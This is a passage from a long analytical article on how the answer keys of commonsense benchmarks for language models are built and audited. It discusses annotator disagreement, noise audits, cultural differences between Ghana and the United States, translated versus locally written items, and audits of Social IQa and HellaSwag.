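In the most common conflict, which covered 32% of the tweets, workers chose "up to 24 hours" and models chose "more than 30 days." For example, one tweet was about shopping for a church's summer Bible school in Tahlequah, Oklahoma. The models inferred that the author lived there, while the workers chose "up to 24 hours." Yu and colleagues examined 353 conflicts of this type and judged that in 266 of them the workers had estimated how long the author would be at the place mentioned in the tweet, rather than in the city. If so, many workers answered a different question from the one intended, and checking whether they agreed with one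 another could not have revealed the problem. Asking "Does the author live in this city?" would probably have worked better.

The researchers dropped tweets whose meaning stayed unclear. Where they chose between conflicting labels, they kept the models' label 269 times and the workers' fewer than 30 times. Against the finished answer key, the workers' labels had an F1 score of 0.37, while the best model, GLM-4V, reached 0.86. GLM-4V had not been an annotator, so it wasn't matching its own votes. Still, these scores can't show that models understand duration better than people do, because the key mostly follows the models where people disagree with them.

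### A noise audit

If some disagreement remains however carefully researchers filter, it helps to know where it comes from. Kejriwal and colleagues borrowed a method from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about why professionals such as judges reach different verdicts on the same case. An audit puts the labels in a grid, with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt, and splits up the variation:

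- Level noise shows how much stricter some people are than others.
- Pattern noise concerns differences that depend on the prompt, as when a judge is harsh in general but lenient towards white-collar crime.
- System noise is the total variation in the grid.

The first part of the audit covered 2,379 prompts from the TG-CSR benchmark, in two formats. Three doctoral students and three of the researchers annotated them. In the second part, crowdworkers labelled ComVE's 2,000 sentences.

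Pattern noise was hard to define. The study's first version is the standard deviation of the prompts' average labels. If everyone labels the same 60 of 100 prompts plausible and the other 40 implausible, this equals 0.49 even though there is no noise. The researchers therefore added a second version, which measures how much the standard deviation of the labels within each prompt varies from prompt to prompt. On TG-CSR, this was 0.22 to 0.23 in every subject and format, and the matching system noise was 0.33 to 0.36.

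The second version has its own flaw, which Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. It measures how unevenly disagreement is spread over the prompts, not how much disagreement there is. If five people split three to two on every prompt, the measure would be 0, even though they could hardly disagree more.

A better estimate comes from the residual, the variance that neither people's strictness nor the prompts' average labels explain. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.07. Level noise is a standard deviation, so it should be compared with the residual's square root, which is 0.22 to 0.27, or about four to twelve times the level noise in seven of the eight datasets. The study instead compares level noise with the residual itself and describes the two as roughly equal. It therefore understates its main finding that people differ far more about particular prompts than in how strict they are.

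Screening did not remove these differences. When the researchers kept only ComVE workers who had labelled many sentences, level noise fell below 0.05, but pattern noise stayed about the same. One disputed sentence was "a dog plays volleyball", which the researchers suggest athletic dog owners may see differently from others.

### Small differences between models

Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that a lead of three to five points on a commonsense test may not mean that one system is better. They base this on TG-CSR, where the 95% confidence intervals for single annotators' accuracy extended about that far in each direction. Those intervals mostly reflect the number of prompts in the test. Someone who scores 90% on 300 prompts has an interval of 3.4 points either way, even if nobody disputes any answer.

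Their test of ChatGPT gives a better idea of how disputed labels affect a model's score. They drew 100 ComVE sentences from each level of agreement and scored the model against both the workers' majority labels and the benchmark's published labels.

| Workers' votes | Sentences in the full set | Accuracy, majority as key | Accuracy, published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
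| Four to one | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| Three to two | 254 | 70% | 76% |

Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is 90.6% with one key and 90.4% with the other. The changes happen to cancel out. If they had gone in the same direction, the choice of key would have moved the same model's score by almost two points.

A few changed labels can erase or reverse a one-point lead. Suppose two models give different answers to 40 items in a two-option test of 1,000. Model A matches the answer key on 25 of them and Model B on the other 15, so A leads by one percentage point. If another panel of voters had chosen the other answer on five of A's 25, the models would be tied. People are also likely to disagree on the items where models disagree. According to the study, several older models on the leaderboard of CosmosQA, a reading test, were less than a point apart.

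A significance test doesn't solve this, because it treats the answer key as fixed. Scoring both models against several keys, each built from a different random selection of the votes, would show whether the leading model stays ahead.

### What human accuracy measures

Benchmark papers usually print a human score beside the models' scores. Readers treat it as the level to beat, even though the answer key also came from people. Human accuracy on Social IQa is 90% or lower, and Kejriwal and colleagues doubt that a typical person is wrong about the other 10%, since the questions need no expert knowledge.

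One precaution when scoring annotators is to leave each annotator's own vote out of the answer key. For TG-CSR, the researchers scored each of the six annotators against the most common label among the other five, and most scored above 85%. For ComVE, they scored each worker against the other four and skipped sentences on which those four were tied.

Under that last rule, when five workers split three to two on a sentence, the only votes that count are scored as errors. Each member of the majority faces a tie among the other four, so the method skips that vote. Each member of the minority faces a three-to-one majority and is marked wrong. The same published counts give a pooled worker accuracy of 89.1% under this rule, 86.1% if ties earn half a point, and 90.0% if each person's own vote stays in the key.

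The number of people behind the human score matters even more. HellaSwag's 95.6% is the accuracy of a majority vote among five people, while MC-TACO's 75.8% is the accuracy of one expert, whose judgments had to match every label on a question. If errors are independent, five people who each score 80% alone will score 94% by majority vote. A model therefore needs a much higher score to match a panel than to match an individual.

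A model can also outscore every individual without having better common sense than any of them. If the key is made by majority vote, a model that always predicts the most popular answer would score 100%, while the people whose votes made the key score about 90%. A "superhuman" score on such a test can mean only that the model predicts the majority answer better than an individual does.

### Discarding disagreement or keeping it

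Zhou and colleagues built MC-TACO by discarding every candidate on which four workers did not all agree. One argument for this is that a wrong or arbitrary key penalises good answers. Labelling errors occur even in tests with far more objective answers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. A test of clear cases is also easier to interpret, because a model that fails an item everyone agrees on has clearly made a mistake.

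Requiring unanimity makes the test easier and narrower. Keeping only ComVE's unanimous sentences would raise ChatGPT's score from about 90% to 95% and remove the sentences on which it does worst. A unanimity rule also discards sound items, because a single voter's mistake is enough to exclude one.

The opposite view is that the spread of votes is information about the item. Eichel and Schulte Im Walde argue that researchers should preserve disagreement about plausibility because the boundary between plausible and implausible isn't sharp. They cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), among others, as earlier work that takes this position. James describes one way to preserve disagreement, called soft labels, where the dataset stores the share of votes for each label. A model's confidence should then reflect how much people agree.

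Soft labels need many more votes than majority labels do. If three of five people accept the café, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. A split among five people is therefore too imprecise to treat as a fact about the public, and a percentage based on it would be as arbitrary as a single answer key.

Keeping disagreement also means keeping errors, unless someone can tell the two apart. Eichel and Schulte Im Walde wanted to preserve unusual opinions, but they removed raters whose average overlap with the others was 0.4 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and then reported an average of 0.64. Some of the people they removed may have held such opinions. Asking the same person again a few weeks later would help distinguish errors from disagreement, because someone who misread the item will often change their answer,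 while someone who sees the situation differently will probably repeat it.

For a test with one key per item, discarding contested items is the better choice, as long as the makers report how many they dropped and don't present the result as a test of common sense in general. They can still release the votes. Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023), in *TG-CSR*, published all six annotators' individual labels, and Kejriwal and colleagues urge other benchmark makers to do the same. With these labels, which can't be recovered from the majority label, anyone can score a model on the clear items alone or look separately at how it handles the contested ones.

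### Agreement on a bad item

All these measures assess reliability (whether other people would give the same labels), not validity (whether the item tests what its makers intended). Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. James adds that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can tight deadlines, because hurried people fall back on the same shortcuts.

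Asking trivial questions is the easiest way to get a perfect kappa. Workers would vote almost unanimously on "What happened to Dana's phone?" because the answer is in the stem. They would also agree on an item with one sensible option and two absurd ones, which a model could answer correctly without reading the stem. Workers who paste every question into the same chatbot will agree with one another too, and their labels will look more reliable than those of people who read each item and think about it.

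## Whose common sense the answer key records

Annotators can read every item carefully, agree with one another and still produce an answer key that people elsewhere would reject. Five city dwellers may all expect Dana to ask a passer-by for directions, while five people from a suburb where everyone drives might expect her to turn back, because she could walk there for half an hour without meeting anybody. Agreement would be high within each group, so an agreement coefficient calculated on one group could not reveal the difference. To find out whose common sense a key records, researchers have to decide what makes a belief common and then ask people from more than one place whether they hold it.

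### Two questions about each statement

Common sense is usually defined as what all sensible people know, but this is circular, because people also call someone sensible for having common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, avoid having to decide who is sensible by asking people whether they agree with a statement and whether they think most other people would.

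The second question asks whether other people hold the same belief, because people use common sense to deal with one another. A driver at a green light has to know that red means stop and expect the drivers on the cross street to know it too. If everyone held a belief but thought it unusual, nobody could rely on others to act on it.

Let $p_i$ be the share of people who agree with statement $i$. The statement's consensus is

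$$c_i = 2\left|p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Its awareness $a_i$ is the share of people who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The "commonsensicality" of the statement is the geometric mean of the two:

$$m_i = \sqrt{c_i\,a_i}$$

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of them expected most others to agree. Consensus is 2 × (19/22 − 0.5) ≈ 0.73, awareness is 0.95 and the score is 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", so consensus is 0.14 and the score couldn't exceed 0.38 even if everyone had predicted the majority correctly. An answer key that records only the majority answer would list both statements as "agree".

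Similarly, a person's score combines the share of statements on which they side with the majority and the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view. Someone who sides with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and predicts its view correctly on 45 scores $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.9}$, or 85%. A villager who rejects the café as Dana's next step, but knows that most people would accept it, therefore loses credit on only one of the two measures.

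### How much people shared

Whiting and Watts recruited 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk, and each person rated 50 statements drawn at random from a set of 4,407. About 23 people rated each statement. Some statements came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, the sources behind CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. Others came from news articles, political campaign emails and books of aphorisms. The researchers also asked people to write some.

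*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) is based on the same survey. Nguyen and colleagues report that all but ten of the 2,141 people first recruited were from the United States. About 62% of the final sample had at least a four-year college degree. The results therefore describe how much a fairly educated group of Americans agree with one another. Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania publication, reports that Whiting and Watts see a cross-cultural study as the logical next step.

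Plainly worded, fact-like statements about everyday physical reality scored highest. People who were better at reading others' emotions scored higher, but age and gender made no clear difference. Old and young people, or men and women, may still hold different beliefs, because two groups can disagree about many statements yet side with the overall majority equally often.

*Common sense is not actually very common*, a short article about the study, reports that about 44% of the statements passed a 75% threshold, and 6.6% passed when everyone had to agree. Unanimity is a harsh test with 23 raters, because even if 95% of the population accepts a statement, 23 random people will all accept it only 31% of the time.

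Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs a large group has in common. They looked for groups of people who gave the same answers to both questions on every statement in a set. A population has "pq common sense" if a fraction $p$ of its members share a fraction $q$ of the statements in this way. Each person had rated only about 1% of the statements, so they used a model to predict the missing answers, according to CSSLab, Watts's research group.

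According to Liu's (2024) seminar slides on the study, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, the researchers used 50 statements that ranged from contested to widely accepted. They calculated that about 8% of people shared a quarter of the statements and almost nobody shared half. These figures are probably too high, because the model used to calculate them tended to overestimate agreement.

But people are much less likely to share a whole set of beliefs than any one of them. If 90% of people gave the most common pair of answers to each statement, independently of their other answers, only 28% would give those answers to every statement in a given set of 12, and 7% in a given set of 25. The small groups therefore show that few people have the same set of beliefs, but people could still broadly agree on most single statements. For the same reason, hardly anyone would agree with every key in a test of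 1,000 items, even if 95% of people agreed with each one.

### Language models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues put both questions to 35 language models, including GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Opus and 25 models with downloadable weights. They asked each question in a separate chat so that one answer couldn't influence the other. To compare a model with a person, they scored the model on the same 50 statements that the person had rated.

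The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five of the 35 models fell below the human median, and Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third of the participants. Size and general ability mattered less than one might expect. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model with about 11 billion parameters, scored 80.4% across all the statements, while the best version of GPT-4 scored 80.6%. Among the 24 models that also had a rating on LMArena, where users choose between two models' replies, common-sense scores had no significant correlation with those ratings.

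These ranks depend heavily on which statements the models had to judge. Almost a third came from campaign emails and aphorisms, and a model that is careful about politics or takes proverbs literally will disagree with many people about these. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that eighty percent of success is showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree, which is hard to call a lack of common sense. Almost all the models did better when Nguyen and colleagues counted only facts or only statements about the physical world. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models.

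A second comparison treated each model as a simulated population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 70%, the researchers counted 70% of its population as agreeing. They scored every statement within that population and compared those scores with the human ones. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample.

The split-half baseline makes the models look closer to people than they were. Each half has only about 12 raters per statement, so much of the difference between the halves is chance. By the standard correction for the number of raters, a model that gave every statement its true score would correlate at about 0.87 with the full sample. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer, as if everyone agreed, so they couldn't reproduce people's disagreement over some statements.

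An answer key has the same fault. If the key for the statement about showing up is "agree", a model that disagrees gets no credit, although 43% of the statement's raters also disagreed. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that high accuracy shows only that a model resembles the benchmark's designer. That conclusion is too strong for benchmarks that kept only items on which several checkers agreed, and whose makers never meant to include aphorisms or campaign slogans. Still, three to five checkers from one platform are a small sample of "most people".

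### Two annotators and "most adults"

*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, a January 2026 benchmark, uses the two questions as a quality check. Each option joins two possible answers to a CommonsenseQA question with "and", "or" or "neither … nor", so the answer key depends on whether each answer is plausible by itself. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and narrowed them to three right and four wrong per question.

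Two annotators then checked all seven answers to 250 questions, half of the test set. They gave their own view of each label and what they thought most adults would say, going by what an average adult knows without "formal education, technical expertise, or domain-specific facts". A third person settled disagreements and every answer marked "maybe".

Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.84 for the annotators' own beliefs and 0.91 for what they thought others believed. (The benchmark's makers call the former "awareness" and the latter "consensus", whereas Whiting and Watts calculate consensus from people's own beliefs and awareness from their predictions.)

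The higher figure shows that the two annotators had similar ideas about what most adults think, but not that those ideas were right. Whiting and Watts could compare people's predictions with the answers of about 23 others, but here nobody asked the other adults. The guideline also doesn't specify a country for its average adult. Two people with similar backgrounds can easily agree about "most adults" while picturing only the adults they know.

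The check found that, after the third person's decisions, 89.2% of the "and" items had correct keys, but only 73.6% of the "neither … nor" items did. An "and" key is correct only if both answers are plausible, and a "neither … nor" key only if both are implausible. If errors are independent and affect only the answers in the key, these figures imply that about 94% of the answers labelled right were plausible, but only about 86% of those labelled wrong were implausible.

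### The same questions in Ghana and the United States

Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, asked people in two countries what the answer should be. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, chose 200 questions whose keys Ghanaians would probably dispute: 77 from CommonsenseQA, 53 from Social IQa and 70 from PIQA. The major crowdsourcing platforms don't operate in Ghana, so the researchers recruited 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers through social media and email. They built the new items in four steps:

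1. Volunteers in each country wrote a right answer to each question and a distractor that would take some thought to reject.
2. Volunteers rated how likely each answer was, from 1 to 5.
3. The researchers took one highly rated and one poorly rated answer from each country. If the two countries' favourites were too similar, they moved down the list until they found a contrast.
4. Volunteers chose the best of the four answers for their own culture. The researchers kept a question only if at least three quarters of the annotators in each country agreed and their choice matched the ratings.

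Of 225 questions, including 25 that the researchers added after feedback from volunteers, 175 remained in the final set. Each has a version set in Ghana, one set in the United States and one without a cultural setting, which makes 525 items. One question asks where someone might save coins. The Ghanaian answer is a susu box and the American answer is a piggy bank, while the distractors are an asanka (a grinding bowl) and a wishing well.

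In the final vote, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 among the Ghanaians and 0.86 among the Americans. Agreement was high within each group, but the two groups' answers differed. A project that had recruited in only one country would have seen high agreement and no sign that people in the other country would answer differently.

The language models mostly chose the American answers. When a question had no cultural setting, Llama 3 70B chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian answer 23% of the time. Given only the options, it chose each about 42% of the time, so the style of the answers doesn't explain the difference. It chose the local answer in 77% of items set in the United States and 60% of those set in Ghana.

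The 60% understates what the model had learned about Ghana. When its only options were the Ghanaian answer and the Ghanaian distractor, it was right 88% of the time. Its main error was choosing American answers even when the question was about Ghana. A benchmark with an American answer key would count those answers as common sense.

These items can't show how often the two countries disagree about ordinary benchmark questions. Acquaye chose the questions because Ghanaians would probably reject their answer keys, and the researchers then selected answers for contrast. The volunteers were also younger than the general population, and the majority view within a country may not reflect the views of smaller ethnic groups.

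### Writing locally and translating

Translating a benchmark into other languages takes less work than writing new questions for each one, since the writers invent each question only once. *Global PIQA* (2025) has a set of translated items and a set that speakers of each language wrote themselves.

| | Locally written items | Translated items |
|---|---|---|
| Language varieties | 136 | 131 |
| Items per variety | 100 | 103 (101 in one language) |
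| Options | 2 | 4 |
| Writers | 146 groups, with native speakers checking every item | Two native English speakers |
| Content | 59.9% tied to a particular culture | As free of local customs as possible |

For the translated set, a language model translated 109 English questions and native speakers corrected the results, changing about 13% of the characters on average. The organisers dropped six questions from every language because they failed in too many languages or were too unclear to begin with. One was about sugar melting as opposed to dissolving, but at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for both. Two questions about compass directions had no equivalent in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language without words for north, south, east and west.

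The local writers had to produce items that an average native speaker would probably get right, and the organisers encouraged them to draw on local food, customs, objects and folklore. One group read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural and realistic. Sixteen groups started from drafts written by language models, but these were little help, and the two groups that reported how many they kept had kept 15% and 22%. In a final check, authors still changed 7.3% of the items in the original language.

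The two sets can give very different estimates of how well models do in a language. The table shows the best score by any model for six languages. Because guessing would score 25% on average on the translated items and 50% on the local ones, the percentages in brackets rescale each score so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Language | Translated items | Local items |
|---|---|---|
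| Lingala | 92% (89%) | 72% (44%) |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% (93%) | 76% (52%) |
| Isoko | 60% (47%) | 96% (92%) |
| Urhobo | 66% (55%) | 89% (78%) |
| Idoma | 37% (16%) | 75% (50%) |
| Ekpeye | 33% (11%) | 65% (30%) |

Models did worse on the local items in Lingala and Malagasy than on the translated ones. They could evidently handle both languages well enough, so they most likely lacked information about life where people speak them. A researcher who used only the translated items would have concluded that the models had almost mastered everyday knowledge in both languages.

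The other four languages show the opposite pattern, which is harder to explain. Models probably read Ekpeye, Idoma and Urhobo badly too, since the machine translations into these languages needed the most correction, but that should have lowered their scores on the local items as well. Perhaps the local writers wrote easier questions, since nobody matched the difficulty across languages. Translated items are therefore better for comparing languages, and local items are better for finding out whether a model knows what the speakers of a language know.

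### Whether physical facts are the same everywhere

A narrow pool of annotators should do less harm on physical questions than on social ones, because ice melts in Accra just as it does in Boston. The American survey offers some support for this. Facts scored 9.4 points higher on commonsensicality than opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that people systematically overestimate how many others agree with religious statements, but are almost exactly right on average about technical ones.

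That survey shows only that Americans agree more with one another about physical facts, not whether people elsewhere agree with them. The translated half of *Global PIQA* is better evidence, because native speakers of 131 language varieties checked that each question and its answer were still valid, and only six of 109 questions had to be removed. But the English-language writers had deliberately avoided anything local, so these questions were more likely than an ordinary sample to remain valid abroad.

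Acquaye and colleagues found that Ghanaians and Americans answer some physical questions differently. More than a third of their original 200 questions came from PIQA. For drying herbs, Ghanaians favoured the sun and Americans a food dehydrator. Both methods work in both countries, but the weather and the equipment people own differ. Llama 3 70B correctly answered 8 of 19 questions about architecture and housing in the Ghanaian versions and 16 of 19 in the American versions.

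Whether a question is physical or social matters less than whether its answer key records what works or what people usually do. Nobody can inflate a tin can to make a pillow, so any group of annotators could have checked that PIQA item. In PIQA's item about keeping clocks accurate, both solutions work and the key is the more convenient one, so the answer depends on what people have at home. Social questions usually have this second kind of key, which is a good reason to expect more trouble with them.

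None of these studies measured how much more. Doing so would require people in several countries to rate the same random sample of physical and social items. Acquaye and colleagues had people in two countries rate the same questions, but chose the questions by hand, and the local items in *Global PIQA* differ from one language to the next. Its 59.9% share of culture-specific items doesn't measure the difference either, because the organisers picked such items first from a pool of about 29,000 that often contained mostly general ones.

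A project can still reduce the problem by asking a few people from another country to rate the items that depend on habit, then dropping or rewriting any item for which they prefer a different answer. If it can afford only American workers, it can set Dana's walk in an American city, so that the item is at least about a place the annotators know.

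## Audits of finished benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Once a benchmark is widely used, other researchers sometimes check its questions one at a time and count the bad ones. Three recent audits cover the commonsense benchmarks. In one, researchers read nearly 2,000 questions from Social IQa. In another, a language model read more than 10,000 questions from HellaSwag. In the third, BenchMarker, several models checked samples from twelve benchmarks for online copies of the questions, shortcuts and writing faults.

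### Two researchers read Social IQa

In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026) audited three tests of social reasoning, the largest of which is Social IQa. They used its development set of 1,954 questions because the test set isn't public. A senior researcher wrote the guidelines and supervised the two researchers who reviewed each question.

| Type of fault | Questions | Typical examples |
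|---|---|---|
| Structural | 85 | Duplicate questions, repeated options, broken grammar |
| Semantic | 361 | An action given to the wrong person, events in an impossible order, a question too vague to have one best answer |
| Pragmatic | 130 | Motives or reactions that nobody would expect in real life |

In total, 576 questions, or 29.5% of the set, were faulty. Mousavi and colleagues scored five models on the full set and on the 1,378 questions left after removing the faulty ones. The last column below is calculated from their rounded percentages, so it could be off by about three points. All five are older models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and o1 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024.

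| Model | All 1,954 | The 1,378 kept | The 576 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so most of the models did only moderately better than chance on the removed questions. Of the top two models, GPT-4 leads o1 by one point on the full set but trails it by two on the cleaned set, apparently because GPT-4's answers matched more of the disputed keys.

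Higher scores after cleaning don't prove that the removed questions were faulty, because deleting any questions a model missed raises its score. GPT-4 missed about 371 questions, and deleting any 200 of those would have raised its score from 81% to 90%. This matters because Mousavi and colleagues used the models' answers to look for faults, checking the question when a model lost credit for an answer that looked reasonable. They don't say whether the reviewers saw those answers when judging the questions, or how often the two reviewers agreed. The pragmatic faults are the most open to dispute, since a reaction that seems unrealistic to one person may seem normal to another.

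They also note that o1's 92% is above the human accuracy of 87%, but the human figure comes from the full set, including the faulty questions. People would probably do better on the cleaned set too. In the 250-item rating study, people's majority vote matched the key on 94.4% of the Social IQa items that the ratings hadn't flagged.

In a further test, GPT-4o reworded each of the 1,378 questions in five ways, and the models' scores varied noticeably between versions. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that high scores on the benchmark reflect sensitivity to wording more than reasoning. However, they checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand. A small change in how a story describes somebody can change which reaction is most plausible, so some of the variation may come from the new questions rather than the models.

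### Claude reads HellaSwag

Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, annotate all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. In the first round, Claude looked for grammatical errors and nonsense in the stem, the key and the wrong endings. In the second round, it saw four complete texts, each made of the stem and one ending, and answered four questions:

1. Is the text labelled correct really the best one?
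2. Are any of the others equally good?
3. Are all four implausible or nonsensical?
4. Which is the worst?

| What Claude found | All questions | From video captions | From WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical error or typo in the stem | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Nonsense in at least one wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| A better ending than the key | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Another ending as good as the key | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
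| Four implausible endings | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| No fault in the first round | 4.9% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Chizhov and colleagues don't report having people check any of these labels, and several of them look doubtful.

The 21.1% is hard to reconcile with the human accuracy of more than 95% that Zellers and colleagues report. People can only guess between two equally good endings and would get about half of such questions wrong, so at most about a tenth of the questions can be true ties. In many of the other questions in the 21.1%, people must see a difference that Claude thought too small to matter. Those questions have a best answer, though they may still be poor questions.

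Claude's instructions probably inflated the count of hopeless questions. They include a worked example in which all four endings are supposedly implausible. The stem is about a cheerleading team, and in the key the team begins a routine in which some girls run with streamers and the others hold girls up for stunts, which is ordinary for cheerleaders. In the first round, before Claude saw this example, it called only 1.5% of the keys nonsense.

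The prompt also gave Claude the answer key in both rounds. Chizhov and colleagues did this to avoid relying on Claude's own solutions, but it probably made Claude more likely to accept the key, so the 3.7% figure for better endings may be too low.

The audit attributes the caption questions and their poor grammar to the language model GPT. But Zellers and colleagues used GPT only to write the wrong endings. The stems are captions that people wrote for videos. They often break off mid-sentence, for example after "He", and Claude may have marked this as an error despite instructions not to.

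Whether a nonsensical wrong ending is a fault depends on the test's purpose. Zellers and colleagues wanted wrong endings that were "ridiculous to humans" but fooled the models of the time. Chizhov and colleagues object that an absurd ending makes the correct answer stand out. This difference explains much of why Claude faulted 95% of the questions in its first round, while Edwin Chen, in an earlier check of 300 questions that Chizhov and colleagues cite, estimated that 36% had errors.

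### What 68% unchanged predictions mean

Chizhov and colleagues also tested ten models without the stem. For caption questions, they kept the opening words of the last sentence so that the endings still had a sentence to complete. On average, 68% of the predictions stayed the same. Small models also kept most of their predictions when meaningless placeholder Latin replaced the stem. Memorised answers can't fully explain this, because many of the unchanged predictions were wrong. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the stem isn't decisive in about 68% of cases and that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure commonsense reasoning.

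That conclusion goes too far. A model that is usually right with the stem and often right without it will give many of the same answers anyway. Under likelihood scoring, Qwen-2.5 32B was right on 84% of questions with the stem and 62% without it. Even if the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would match on about 54% of questions:

$$0.84 \times 0.62 + \frac{0.16 \times 0.38}{3} \approx 0.54$$

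The actual figure was 71%. The stem raised this model's accuracy by 22 points, and OLMo-2's by 36 points when OLMo-2 saw all the options and chose one, so both models were clearly using the stem.

The accuracy without the stem is the more serious finding, because 62% is far above the 25% expected from guessing. The models may have reached it through flaws in the endings or by working out the missing context. For 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the correct ending without the stem, and for 39%, at least seven did. Length was one clue, as Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was.

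### Requirements for a good item

From these results, Chizhov and colleagues drew up five requirements for commonsense benchmarks:

- **Grammar.** All text is free of errors and typos, including the wrong options. Researchers who want to test how models cope with errors should add them to a separate version.
- **Sense.** Every option is coherent by itself. A wrong option should be wrong only because it doesn't fit the stem.
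- **A distinct key.** The key fits the stem substantially better than the other options. If the format allows several correct options, they should be about equally good.
- **Length.** The options have similar lengths, and the key is the longest, the shortest or in between equally often.
- **Content.** Nothing is toxic or unethical, and questions for small models should preferably avoid specialised professional knowledge.

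The list should also include a requirement that a question be hard to answer without its stem. Dana's suitcase option meets all five current requirements, even though anyone can reject it without reading the stem.

Chizhov and colleagues then filtered HellaSwag and called the result GoldenSwag. Many questions fail more than one filter, so the number each filter removed depends on the order in which they applied the filters.

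| Filter | Questions that fail | Newly removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 6 | 6 | 10,036 |
| Nonsense or bad grammar in the stem | 4,065 | 4,064 | 5,972 |
| Nonsense or bad grammar in the key | 711 | 191 | 5,781 |
| Bad grammar in a wrong ending | 3,953 | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Claude preferred another ending | 370 | 89 | 3,717 |
| All endings implausible | 409 | 23 | 3,694 |
| Several equally good endings | 2,121 | 583 | 3,111 |
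| Shortest ending more than 30% shorter than the longest | 802 | 96 | 3,015 |
| Shortest ending 15–30% shorter, and the key is longest | 1,270 | 414 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of ten models right without the stem | 3,963 | 1,076 | 1,525 |

The first three filters after the one for toxic content mostly check grammar, and they account for nearly three quarters of the removals. About a third of HellaSwag's questions were about what happens next in a filmed scene, but only 27 of the 1,525 questions left in GoldenSwag come from video captions. The other 1,498 come from WikiHow and are about how a how-to article continues. If Claude did mistake unfinished sentences for bad grammar, the filters removed many sound questions.

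GoldenSwag also doesn't meet its makers' second requirement, because none of the filters removes questions with nonsensical wrong endings. Claude found such endings in 84.5% of the questions. Removing every question with a fault in the first round would have left only about 490 of the 10,042, even before the checks for ties and length.

Without the stem, the smaller models scored below chance on GoldenSwag. This doesn't show that the filtering worked, because the last filter had removed the questions that these same models tended to get right without the stem. The filtering can only be tested with models that took no part in it. PleIAs' *GoldenSwag* collection on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face also contains Claude's annotations, so anyone who distrusts the grammar labels can filter the questions without using those labels.

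### Nineteen rules from exams

BenchMarker, by Balepur and colleagues, applies the same three checks to every benchmark. They ran it on twelve benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each.

The program searches Google for each item's stem and key, and GPT-5 decides whether the question and its answer appear online almost word for word. A model may have seen such a copy in training. An item counts as having a shortcut if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) find the key from the options alone but fail to guess the missing question. A model also checks each item for writing faults against 19 rules, one at a time, using a definition and six examples for each rule.

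The rules come from a rubric that Tarrant and colleagues applied to nursing exams in 2006. The table shows how often items broke nine of these rules. The first column combines four sets taken from student exams: ARC (school science), MMLU (many academic subjects), and the mathematics tests AQuA and SAT.

| Rule | Student exams | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
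| The stem asks one focused question | 25% | 36% | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| The stem states the whole problem | 11% | 57% | 96% | 80% | 77% |
| There is a single best answer | 8% | 45% | 18% | 17% | 32% |
| There is no unnecessary text | 36% | 44% | 92% | 53% | 81% |
| The wording is clear | 6% | 51% | 99% | 54% | 56% |
| All distractors are plausible | 11% | 78% | 74% | 36% | 41% |
| The options match each other and the stem in grammar | 5% | 65% | 68% | 17% | 48% |
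| No logical clue reveals the key | 7% | 71% | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| The options are similar in length and detail | 15% | 37% | 52% | 6% | 45% |

The other ten rules forbid negative stems, fill-in-the-blank sentences, "all of the above", "none of the above", options that combine other options, absolute terms, vague terms such as "often", and numbers out of order. They also forbid keys that repeat words from the stem and keys that combine elements found across the distractors.

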